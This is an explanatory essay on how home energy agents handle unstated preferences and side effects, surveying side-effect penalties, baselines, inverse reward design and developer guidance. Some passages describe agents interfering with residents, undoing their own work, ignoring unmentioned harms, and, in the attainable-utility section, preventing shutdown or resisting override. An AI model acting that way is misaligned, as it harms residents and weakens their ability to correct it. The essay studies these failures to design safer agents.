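# How Home Automation and Energy Agents Should Handle Unstated Preferences and Side Effects

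## What a household leaves unsaid when it hands control to an optimizer

A home energy management system is software that runs a household's larger electrical loads, such as heating and cooling, hot water and a car charger, and times them to lower the electricity bill. Older systems follow a few fixed rules. Newer ones plan hours ahead, and in some recent research versions a large language model takes requests in plain language and sets the schedules itself. A household agent is any such software that controls devices for the residents and chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Its objective is the quantity it tries to minimize or maximize, which in most of these systems is the electricity bill.

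A resident who asks for a lower bill has stated only one of many preferences. The household may also have a baby asleep upstairs, a father-in-law who suffers in the heat, or a dishwasher against a bedroom wall. Unstated preferences are things a resident wants, or would object to, but has not told the agent about. They cause trouble because of how an optimizer treats matters nobody has mentioned.

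### How the optimizer works

In *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?*, Ruddick, Coosemans and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 Belgian homes with heat pumps, electric water heaters and car chargers, under a real contract with hourly prices. Their main controller uses model predictive control, planning ahead with a model of the house and revising the plan every 15 minutes. For each revision, it takes in the electricity prices already published for the coming hours, the weather and the state of the house. Where it lacks data, it assumes that the latest reading will hold for the next hour and that later hours will repeat the values from the same times in the preceding 24 hours. It then uses a simplified thermal model of the building to search for the cheapest combination of setpoints (the temperatures the thermostat will hold), water-heater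 power and charging power that respects its constraints over the next 10 to 34 hours.

The system saved an average of €117 a year, or about 32 cents a day, compared with ordinary default controls. A version with perfect forecasts saved €177. Ruddick and colleagues call the savings modest next to the €280 to €680 that an installer charges for such a system, before any subscription. A little discomfort can outweigh a gain this small.

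Much of the saving comes from changing when electricity is used. Under time-of-use pricing, electricity costs more at some hours than at others, and under hourly contracts like the Belgian one, the price can change every hour. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes a dishwasher module that calculates the cost of running in every 90-minute window of the day and recommends the cheapest. A hot-water tank can store energy for later use. *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (Reyes Premer and Kircher, 2025) reports a field test of a controller that heats the tank before large draws. Under time-of-use prices, the controller cut energy costs by 23% on average compared with a heat-pump water heater on standard controls.

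The house itself can also store heat or cold, but residents can feel the resulting temperature changes. A setback is a temporary shift of the setpoint away from the preferred temperature to save energy. If a family likes 24 °C, the agent might let the rooms drift to 26 °C between 4 and 8 p.m., when power is expensive. With precooling, the agent cools the home below its usual temperature earlier in the day, while power is cheap, so that the air conditioner has less to do later. To lower the bill, the agent can therefore leave a precooled house too cold at 2 p.m. and too warm at 7 p.m.

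Sometimes the reason for the shift lies outside the home. Demand response means cutting or shifting electricity use when the grid is strained or power is expensive, usually in return for a payment or a discount. US utilities had about 10.6 million customer accounts in such programmes in 2023, according to the federal energy regulator's annual report, *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (FERC, 2025). That total combines homes and businesses. The market-research firm Parks Associates (2025) puts the number of enrolled homes with smart thermostats at roughly four million.

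Companies adjust many more thermostats outside any utility programme. Everyday Electric (2026), formerly Renew Home, says it operates the country's largest residential virtual power plant, a fleet of home devices that one company controls together. Latitude Media's *An alternative vision of residential flexibility for data centers* reports that the fleet has 8 million devices, most of them thermostats, and that around 80% of customers opt in to the standard programme during initial setup. A household therefore typically hands over control before it has experienced any adjustments, when it is hard to foresee everything it might object to.

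### What the formula leaves out

Without the refinements, the objective is a short sum:

bill = Σₜ pₜ × eₜ

Here t runs over the time slots in the planning period, pₜ is the price of a kilowatt-hour in slot t, and eₜ is the energy the home draws from the grid in that slot. Real systems add other terms, but these are also money on the bill. The Belgian version subtracts what the household earns by selling solar power and adds a monthly fee on its highest 15-minute draw. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts export revenue from the cost of imported power.

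Now suppose that the household also cares about other things, and write down what it would really like to minimize:

true cost = Σₜ pₜ × eₜ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Each z is some other result of the agent's plan, such as degrees of excess warmth in the nursery or minutes of noise after midnight, and each c is what the household would pay to avoid one unit of it. An agent with only the first sum sets every c to zero, which is a much stronger assumption than treating the values as unknown. If a dishwasher cycle costs 31 cents at 9 p.m. and 30 cents at 3 a.m., a bill-only agent runs it at 3 a.m. however loud the machine is, because it counts the one-cent saving and gives the noise no weight.

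Engineers put constraints on what the optimizer can do. Ruddick and colleagues, for example, keep the indoor temperature within a comfort band taken from earlier research. The band is 5 °C wide, moves with the outdoor temperature of recent days, and corresponds to a predicted 10% of people being dissatisfied. It also depends on whether the residents are at home or asleep, which the simulation takes from seven typical daily patterns found among 3,474 Belgian households. These defaults are sensible for a simulation, where there is nobody to ask, but a real home that used them would start out with settings based on other people's idea of comfort.

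A temperature constraint also penalizes discomfort differently from how most people feel it. An extra degree inside the band carries no penalty, so the optimizer will use the full width whenever the tariff makes that worthwhile. At the edge, the penalty becomes prohibitive. Most people's discomfort grows with each degree, and the fourth is worse than the first. Ruddick and colleagues found that all their controllers delivered similar thermal comfort, but a simulation can measure comfort only against the band, so that result would not reflect the discomfort of a resident in the dissatisfied tenth.

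### Four kinds of unstated preference

Comfort is the obvious one. It differs between people and between hours, and it is also the matter that optimizers handle best, since every thermostat at least measures temperature. It comes up when people turn programmes down, too. Berelson, Sloan and Smith, in *You, Too, Can Be a Virtual Power Plant!*, cite a study of common objections to thermostat programmes in which 34% of customers named comfort or convenience. Another 29% chose "don't want someone controlling my stuff", which is a wish about who decides and which no choice of temperature can satisfy. (Two of the three authors work for a company that sells the alternative, messages asking customers to cut their use themselves, so they have some interest in the objections.)

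A temperature reading doesn't show whether a change affects only comfort or also safety. Two extra degrees may annoy one adult but endanger another who is old or ill. In winter, the building can be at risk too. Berelson and colleagues note that customers resist heating cuts partly because they fear frozen pipes.

The optimizer also affects people who didn't set its goal. The resident who installed the app and wrote "cut the bill" may be at the office while a grandmother, a lodger or a sleeping child is in the house. A neighbour behind a thin wall hears the dishwasher but has no access to the app.

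Habits are the most varied group, and include quiet hours, a late shower, and the evening when someone needs the car again after dinner. They are hard to list because the people who have them hardly notice them. Designers miss them too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product reached Asia. In a milder case, from Ruddick and colleagues' simulation, a predictive controller had to guess each car's departure time from earlier charging sessions. When it had full control of the charger, it brought cars to 88.8% charge on average, against a maximum of 95%. A rival controller built on decision trees saved less money but reached 93.3%.

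Residents leave some of these preferences unstated because stating them is a chore. El Makroum and colleagues write that conventional systems make residents translate everyday wishes into technical parameters, which takes time and discourages non-experts. Jonah and colleagues give the example of a request to keep washing machines and dishwashers off during a quiet period, which conventional optimizers cannot process directly. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to read requests and call tools that act on devices or accounts, removes much of this chore. It does not help with the harder problem of preferences that the resident never thinks to mention.

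### Side effects and wrongly stated goals

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its objective neither requires nor measures. The hot nursery and the noise at three in the morning are both side effects. Side effects can also be harmless or pleasant, like a cool house to come home to.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made side effects a research problem in their own right. Its example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper argues that a designer who specifies "perform task X" usually needs something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and that listing and penalizing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

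A wrongly stated goal is a different fault. Suppose a household wants to pay less and tells its agent to use less electricity. These goals are nearly equivalent under a flat tariff but can conflict under time-of-use pricing, because precooling often uses more energy in total while costing less. An agent that minimizes kilowatt-hours would then not precool, and the household would pay more than necessary, even if nobody was ever too hot and no machine ran at night. A rough test is to imagine the result without the unmentioned consequences. If the household would still be unhappy, the goal was wrong and somebody has to replace it. Otherwise, the goal can stay, but the agent also needs to account for something the household didn't mention.

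The line between a side effect and a misstated goal is not always clear. Any harmful side effect can be described as a misstated goal by saying that the household really wanted "a lower bill without making anyone miserable", and Amodei and colleagues do class side effects among the ways of getting an objective wrong. Saisubramanian and colleagues resist this, citing self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed to avoid obstacles and stopped for seagulls that would not move. The users did want the cars to avoid obstacles, and the cars lacked only the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds. This view seems more useful for the home, because "cut the bill" is usually a good goal and the agent lacks knowledge of who is in the house and what bothers them.

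Saisubramanian and colleagues also sort side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether the agent can observe them. A warm living room is a mild problem that passes within the hour, whereas a burst pipe does serious, lasting damage. An agent without a microphone may be unable to detect noise, and even one with a full set of sensors can observe a change without recognizing it as unwelcome. A thermostat can record 28 °C in a bedroom all afternoon without any information that this is a problem. When a task can't be done without a side effect, someone has to decide how much of it to accept, which is awkward when the agent has to weigh an energy bill in dollars against discomfort measured in degrees.

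### One hot afternoon

An invented example measures both savings and discomfort in dollars. On one hot afternoon, the agent can leave the setpoint alone, raise it by 2 °C or raise it by 4 °C, saving $0, $0.80 or $1.40 respectively. The comfort cost, meaning the dollar value of the discomfort the rise causes, is w times the square of the rise in °C, so each further degree adds more discomfort than the one before. The agent does not know w. With probability 0.8, everyone at home tolerates heat well and w is $0.04. With probability 0.2, someone at home is heat-sensitive and w is $0.30.

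For the tolerant household, a 2 °C rise costs 0.04 × 4 = $0.16 in comfort and a 4 °C rise costs 0.04 × 16 = $0.64. For the heat-sensitive one the same rises cost $1.20 and $4.80. Subtracting these from the savings gives the net values:

| Rise in setpoint | Saving on the bill | Net value if w = $0.04 | Net value if w = $0.30 | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
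| 2 °C | $0.80 | +$0.64 | −$0.40 | +$0.43 |
| 4 °C | $1.40 | +$0.76 | −$3.40 | −$0.07 |

An agent that considers only the bill uses the second column and picks 4 °C. An agent that weighs both cases by their probabilities picks 2 °C, because the expected value is +$0.43 for a 2 °C rise (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.40) and −$0.07 for a 4 °C rise (0.8 × 0.76 − 0.2 × 3.40).

The choice would be the same even if the 20% figure were somewhat off. Going from 2 °C to 4 °C earns another $0.60 but adds 12w of comfort cost, so it is worthwhile only if the average w is below $0.05, which requires the chance of a heat-sensitive resident to be below about 4%. Leaving the setpoint alone would be better only if that chance were above roughly 62%.

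Still, a 2 °C change isn't the best choice for either household. The tolerant one would gain most from 4 °C and the heat-sensitive one from no change. The agent chooses a value in between only because it doesn't have the information to tell which household it is serving. The dollar values also have limits, since $4.80 is plausible for a miserable afternoon but absurdly low for heatstroke.

An agent in this position has four broad options. It can limit what it changes, preferring plans that leave the home close to how it would have been without the agent. It can infer the missing preferences from available evidence, such as past thermostat adjustments or a calendar. It can ask the household before it acts, which means interrupting them. Or it can act on a reasonable default and let residents override it by manually changing what it has set.

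## The case for limiting what the agent changes

Neither a household nor the company that built its agent can list everything the household would object to. Limiting what the agent changes doesn't require such a list, because the agent receives a penalty for every change nobody requested, whatever it is. If its plan would alter conditions in the nursery, the saving has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty, even if the agent doesn't know there is a baby upstairs.

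Even a crude penalty for changes improves on the bill-only objective, which gives no weight to effects nobody mentioned. People have usually arranged their homes roughly as they like them, so an arbitrary change is more likely to annoy than please them. If the agent's objective includes a two-cent penalty for shifting a dishwasher cycle, the agent will not move the cycle from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. to save one cent, even though nobody mentioned noise.

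Limiting what the agent changes also helps later corrections to its objective succeed. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats goal-setting as a repeated game in which designers supply an objective, the agent optimizes it, and the designers fix the objective after seeing what went wrong. The fix comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something that the corrected objective needs. But an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

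A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. Only the vase is avoidable. They therefore subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

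Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is the baseline state used to measure its side effects. The function d gives the distance between the two, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Walking through the vase saves only a moment, so a moderate β prevents it, while the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs. For an energy agent, the task reward would be the money saved.

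### Three ways to measure a change

The simplest distance depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. The penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so once a task requires any irreversible step, the agent has no reason to avoid further ones.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, looks at every state the world could be in. The reachability of state y from state x is

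R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the fastest route from x to y, and γ is a number slightly below 1. (If chance affects the route, R is the average of γᴺ under the best plan.) A state the agent is already in has reachability 1, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. The distance is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

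|S| is the number of states, and the "max" means that only losses count. Suppose γ is 0.9 for each quarter-hour and the baseline house is at 24 °C. After a 4 °C setback, the air conditioner needs six quarter-hours to bring the house back, so the reachability of "24 °C" falls from 1 to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. That state adds 0.47 to the sum. If the agent instead lets a pipe freeze and burst, every state with an intact pipe drops to 0, and there are a great many of those.

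Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it will never actually pursue. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the reward it could collect if it took action a now and devoted itself to goal i afterwards. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step:

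penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. For example, an agent might have two auxiliary goals, a hot bath at seven and a car trip at eight, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A plan that lets the tank cool and delays charging cuts these values to 4 and 9, a total change of 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing by 20 and multiplying by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.23, which is subtracted from the agent's reward.

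The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose them because an agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps more goals within reach, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In a home, the nearest thing to an off-switch is the resident's override, and the same reasoning favours penalising an agent that makes itself harder to override. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to useful preparation, such as filling the tank before prices rise in the evening.

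The future-tasks method begins with the reason side effects matter, which is that somebody may want to do something else in the same place later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, pay the agent a bonus for leaving possible later tasks achievable:

bonus(s) = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) is the value of starting task i from state s, again γ raised to the number of steps the task would take. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Krakovna and colleagues make every possible goal state equally likely as the next task, so the designer doesn't have to guess what residents will want. In an environment without randomness, a version of this method that adds a baseline creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

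### From grid worlds to tool permissions

Researchers first tested these methods in grid worlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one world from the 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase stood on the shortest route. In another, the agent could push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out. A third, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, put boxes between the agent and some coins. In a fourth, set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, the undesired behaviour was taking a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it. The table gives the average number of undesired acts per episode for agents that computed their rewards exactly.

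| Reward added to the task | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box cornered | Boxes stuck (two-box Sokoban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state failed whenever the task made returning impossible. The future-tasks agent with a baseline did everything right, but its exact calculation ran out of memory in a world with three boxes. A neural-network approximation handled the three-box world and averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no added reward.

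Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough. This is the best evidence that an agent can protect things nobody has mentioned, because an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others. They also found that with λ above 1, the agent never finished its task by reaching the goal square. Finishing ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unachievable, so the penalty exceeded the reward.

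Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used larger worlds in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). These came from SafeLife, a collection of randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and a careless agent can wreck them. Preserving the ability to pursue a single random goal was enough for the agent to finish its tasks and avoid many side effects.

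These worlds are good at exposing a badly designed penalty, which is what their designers built them for. But none of them includes occupants who can feel hot, so they provide little evidence of how much a household would gain.

More recent work has moved towards language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts λ while the agent runs, so λ doesn't have to be chosen in advance, and gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. A household version would still need a way to register violations, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the hot nursery if nothing recorded it as one.

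Other researchers also focus on irreversibility, and they check individual actions from outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two guards that do this. Progent, from 2025, gives each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR, from 2026, blocks calls that are hard to reverse. A guard of this kind could stop an agent from cancelling an electricity contract, but it would probably allow a change of setpoint, which is easy to reverse.

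### What counts as doing nothing

The baseline matters more in a house than in most grid worlds, because a house changes even when the agent does nothing. Suppose it is 24 °C indoors and 34 °C outside at noon, and without cooling the rooms would reach 30 °C by evening.

One possible baseline is the state of the house when the agent started work. If the house was at 24 °C, any drift from that temperature counts against the agent, so it has a reason to hold 24 °C all day, whatever the energy costs. It also has a reason to work against the residents by reversing the temperature change when someone opens the windows or starts baking. Krakovna and colleagues saw similar behavior in the sushi restaurant, where agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty and a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt.

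The alternative is to compare the house with how it would be if the agent had done nothing. But "doing nothing" can mean at least two things. It could mean leaving the thermostat at 24 °C, in which case a setback to 28 °C is a four-degree change. It could also mean sending no command to the air conditioner, in which case the house warms to 30 °C. Under the second meaning, an agent that lets the nursery reach 30 °C has changed nothing, and cooling the room counts as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

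A good default, meaning what counts as the agent changing nothing, is probably hard to define for all tasks at once. It seems easier to define for a thermostat, because the schedule the residents kept before the agent was installed is a sensible default. Some homes have no such schedule, though, because the residents gave the agent control during initial setup.

Penalizing deviations from a baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a resident asks for the bedroom to be at 20 °C by nine, and the baseline is the temperature the room would have reached without the agent. The agent cools the room and earns its reward at nine, but then has an incentive to let the room warm up again, since every minute at 20 °C counts as a deviation. Researchers call this offsetting. In a grid-world example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts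 it back on the belt, where it breaks.

To prevent this, Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, given everything the agent has already done. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this stepwise baseline in their 2018 work, and it removed offsetting. In a house, the baseline also removes some welcome behaviour. Once the setpoint is at 28 °C, doing nothing leaves it at 28 °C, so the agent gains nothing by turning it back down. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, turning it back even incurs a penalty.

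Krakovna and colleagues had changed their advice by 2020 for this sort of reason. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. They recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning and handling offsetting through the task's reward, which the agent should receive for every moment in which the task is accomplished. For the bedroom, that means asking for 20 °C from nine until seven instead of 20 °C by nine. This seems the better choice for a home, where most setbacks should end.

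### Interfering with the residents

An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible can also interfere with the people it works for. Once a person eats a meal, no future task can use that food, so the agent gains by taking the plate away. Similarly, a long shower empties the hot-water tank, so the agent could turn the heater down beforehand to discourage it.

Krakovna and colleagues respond by counting only the future tasks that would have been achievable by default. They imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline all along, and they give the real agent full credit if it can do each future task at least as quickly as this reference agent. If the shower would have emptied the tank anyway, the agent gets no credit for saving the water. They prove that when nothing in the environment is random, the agent then has no incentive to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, the neural-network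 version took the dish 0.05 times per episode with the baseline and 0.64 times without it.

The proof is weaker when events depend on chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten, the right comparison depends on whether this visitor was going to knock it over today, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to calculate that outside a simulator. Most of what happens in a house also depends on chance. The agent doesn't know whether the teenager was going to take a long shower, so it can't determine exactly what would have happened in its absence.

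### The hot afternoon with a penalty

In the earlier example, the agent can raise the setpoint by 0, 2 or 4 °C and save $0, $0.80 or $1.40. Take the ordinary thermostat setting as the baseline and charge the agent λ dollars for each degree of change. The three options are then worth

- 0 °C: $0
- 2 °C: $0.80 − 2λ
- 4 °C: $1.40 − 4λ

Going from 2 °C to 4 °C earns another $0.60 and adds 2λ to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below $0.30. Going from 0 °C to 2 °C is worthwhile only if λ is below $0.40. The agent picks 4 °C when λ is below $0.30, 2 °C when it is between $0.30 and $0.40, and 0 °C above that. With four in five households tolerant of heat, 2 °C has the highest expected value, but the agent picks it only if the designer sets λ within that ten-cent range.

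That window also moves with the price of electricity. If the price rises by 50%, the savings become $1.20 and $2.10, and the thresholds rise to $0.45 and $0.60. An agent with λ fixed at $0.35 now picks 4 °C, even though 2 °C still has the higher expected net value ($0.83 against $0.63). High prices often come with the hottest weather, so the agent would make its largest changes when they are most dangerous to heat-sensitive people.

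The deeper problem is that λ carries no information about who is at home. The agent makes the same choice for an empty house, where a 4 °C change would save money without making anyone uncomfortable, and for a house with a heat-sensitive grandmother, where it should change nothing. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how far the stated objective might be wrong. That interpretation fits here, because a designer can use λ to express general doubt about the bill as a goal, but not to tell the agent which homes the doubt applies to.

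A defender could fairly answer that the flat penalty per degree is a poor choice. If the penalty is λ times the square of the change, the agent picks 2 °C for any λ between $0.05 and $0.20, so λ is much easier to set. But the squared penalty works better because it is based on knowledge about people, namely that the fourth degree bothers them more than the first, and so it is no longer neutral about what matters.

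### The reversible afternoon

The strongest objection to the whole approach is that a person can't undo a hot afternoon, even though the house recovers from it. By ten at night the rooms are back at 24 °C, the equipment is unharmed and every future task is still available. With γ set to 1, so that slow recovery is not penalized, the relative-reachability penalty for the afternoon is zero. A γ below 1 produces a small penalty, but it measures how long the air conditioner needs to catch up, which has little to do with how anyone felt.

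One reply is to include the resident in the agent's description of the world, so that the penalty also covers effects on the resident that are hard to reverse, such as heatstroke or a missed night's sleep before an exam. This works in principle, but the agent would need to detect the resident's condition and predict how heat affects it, which would be difficult for a thermostat. An agent that can do this hardly needs a general penalty on change. Even then, the penalty may miss a miserable afternoon that has no lasting effect.

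Another reply is to have the penalty track time. Once 2 p.m. has passed, nobody can reach the state "the nursery was cool at 2 p.m. today," so the penalty would treat the hot afternoon as a permanent loss. But it would treat a warm, empty living room at 2 p.m. the same way, so the designer would have to give some states more weight than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback, and a designer could also add a separate penalty for harm to other people. Either way, somebody has to find out what the people in the house care about, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

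The more modest defence is better. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that avoiding the bad behaviours they described was "a bare minimum" for an agent to be both safe and useful, and that designers could also combine such a penalty with human oversight. The penalty is then meant to keep mistakes correctable. If the family has one hot afternoon, somebody complains and the agent does better the next day. This is reasonable for ordinary discomfort, provided that somebody complains, but it doesn't help a person who ends up in hospital after the first afternoon.

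The case for limiting what an agent changes is strong when a change could lead to frozen pipes, spoiled freezer food, deleted schedules or unwanted purchases, which a household may be unable to undo. Most of what an energy agent adjusts is temperature, where a penalty on changes adds mild caution at best.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' written guidance for language models also emphasizes what is hard to undo. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action proportionate to the goal. Models should favour plans that disturb users and non-users as little as possible, and prefer changes they can reverse themselves over changes the user would have to reverse. For instance, a model asked to delete old promotional emails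 should offer to archive them instead.

OpenAI also wants the user and model to share a clear scope of autonomy. This scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and check, and it expires after a set time. A household's version might allow setpoints from 22 to 26 °C, forbid noisy machines after 10 p.m., require approval for any purchase and expire at the end of the summer. This is more useful than a general penalty because it contains information about the household, but the residents have to anticipate problems such as noise themselves.

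The text also warns against bad surprises, defined as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have meant to allow. A hot afternoon isn't durable, so it fits better under another instruction in the same passage, which tells the model to make assumptions that are acceptable across the plausible scenarios when doubt remains. In the worked example, that rules out 4 °C, which costs a heat-sensitive household $3.40, even if such households are so rare that 4 °C has the highest expected value.

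OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, grouping the guidance under five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attention to the circumstances of the people it affects. Both values would apply to the hot nursery, whether or not it cools down by ten.

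Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the revision also lowered the rule on side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can override explicitly. This is sensible for someone who lives alone and sleeps soundly, but in a shared home, the person who waives the rule may not be the one the dishwasher keeps awake. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

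These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A conventional optimizer, such as the controller in the Belgian simulation, doesn't take written instructions like these, so its designers have to build any limit on side effects into its objective or constraints.

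## The case for inferring preferences from behaviour and surroundings

A penalty on change can protect the nursery properly only if somebody has worked out that the nursery matters. Residents constantly give evidence of what matters to them. They turn the heating up when they are cold, run the dishwasher at 9 p.m. although power is cheaper at 3 a.m., and hang blackout blinds in the smallest bedroom. An agent that could interpret this evidence might learn much of what a household wants without asking, including things nobody would think to mention.

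Behaviour can also be more trustworthy than statements. A family that cools the house when electricity is expensive gives up money for comfort, whereas ticking "comfort matters to me" on a form costs nothing. Because the evidence comes from the home itself, it can also help the agent distinguish an empty house from one with a heat-sensitive grandmother.

### From actions to preferences

Ng and Russell set out the basic method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Usually a whole set of reward functions fits, so the method needs some further way to choose among them. Later versions also allow for mistakes, by assuming that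 people take better actions more often without always taking the best one:

P(action | preferences) ∝ exp(k × value of the action under those preferences)

A large k describes someone who nearly always picks the best action, and k = 0 describes someone who picks at random.

Suppose that, before they had an agent, the residents faced the same hot afternoon, with its choice of a 0, 2 or 4 °C rise, and left the setpoint alone knowing the prices. With k at 2 per dollar, a tolerant household would do this about 11% of the time and a heat-sensitive one about 69% of the time, so the chance that someone at home is heat-sensitive rises from 20% to 61%. A second such afternoon raises it to 91%, well above the roughly 62% at which the agent should leave the setpoint alone. This calculation assumes the residents knew the prices. If they never looked at them, they may have left the thermostat alone out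 of habit, and the agent would mistake that habit for sensitivity to heat.

An agent that infers a person's reward function should not simply adopt it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot watching people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. The paper proposes an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips,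 and a robot that read this as a preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the robot can infer that the preference is nearly balanced and make 50 of each, worth 50.

The same action can mean different things, depending on whether someone is teaching the agent or just trying to be comfortable. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot updates its belief based on the person's whole strategy as well as the action it observes. Assistance games are also computationally hard to solve. Most earlier tests had around ten possible goals or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which raised the number to about 10⁴⁰⁰.

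### Treating the request as evidence

A household's request is a kind of behaviour too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that people write an objective with particular situations in mind. The objective is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence elsewhere. In symbols,

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated objective produces in the imagined situations)

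Here β measures how good the person is at choosing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true objective, given the one the person stated.

Suppose a resident writes "cut the bill" in April, when the house needs no cooling. "Cut the bill but keep the nursery below 26 °C" would produce the same schedule, so the request gives no evidence about which one the resident meant. In July, the two instructions produce different schedules. A literal optimizer still gives the nursery's temperature no weight, while an agent using inverse reward design treats that weight as unknown.

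Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer chose an objective for a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to cross a map that was 5% lava. A robot that took the objective literally often drove through the lava. A robot that inferred a range of possible objectives and planned for the worst of them reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions. It could do so even without a lava detector, although it did worse when it had to rely on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.

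The planning rule matters as much as the inference. An agent that maximizes expected value behaves as if the average of the possible objectives were the true one, so its uncertainty makes it no more cautious. If the agent plans for the worst case instead, its choice depends on what it compares each option with. On the hot afternoon, the three options' worst outcomes relative to leaving the setpoint alone are $0, −$0.40 and −$3.40, so the agent changes nothing. Relative to the 4 °C rise, they are −$0.76, −$0.12 and $0, so it chooses that rise. The designer therefore still has to choose a baseline. In Lavaland, the best one was the typical results in the original map, which for a home would probably mean the way it ran before the agent was installed.

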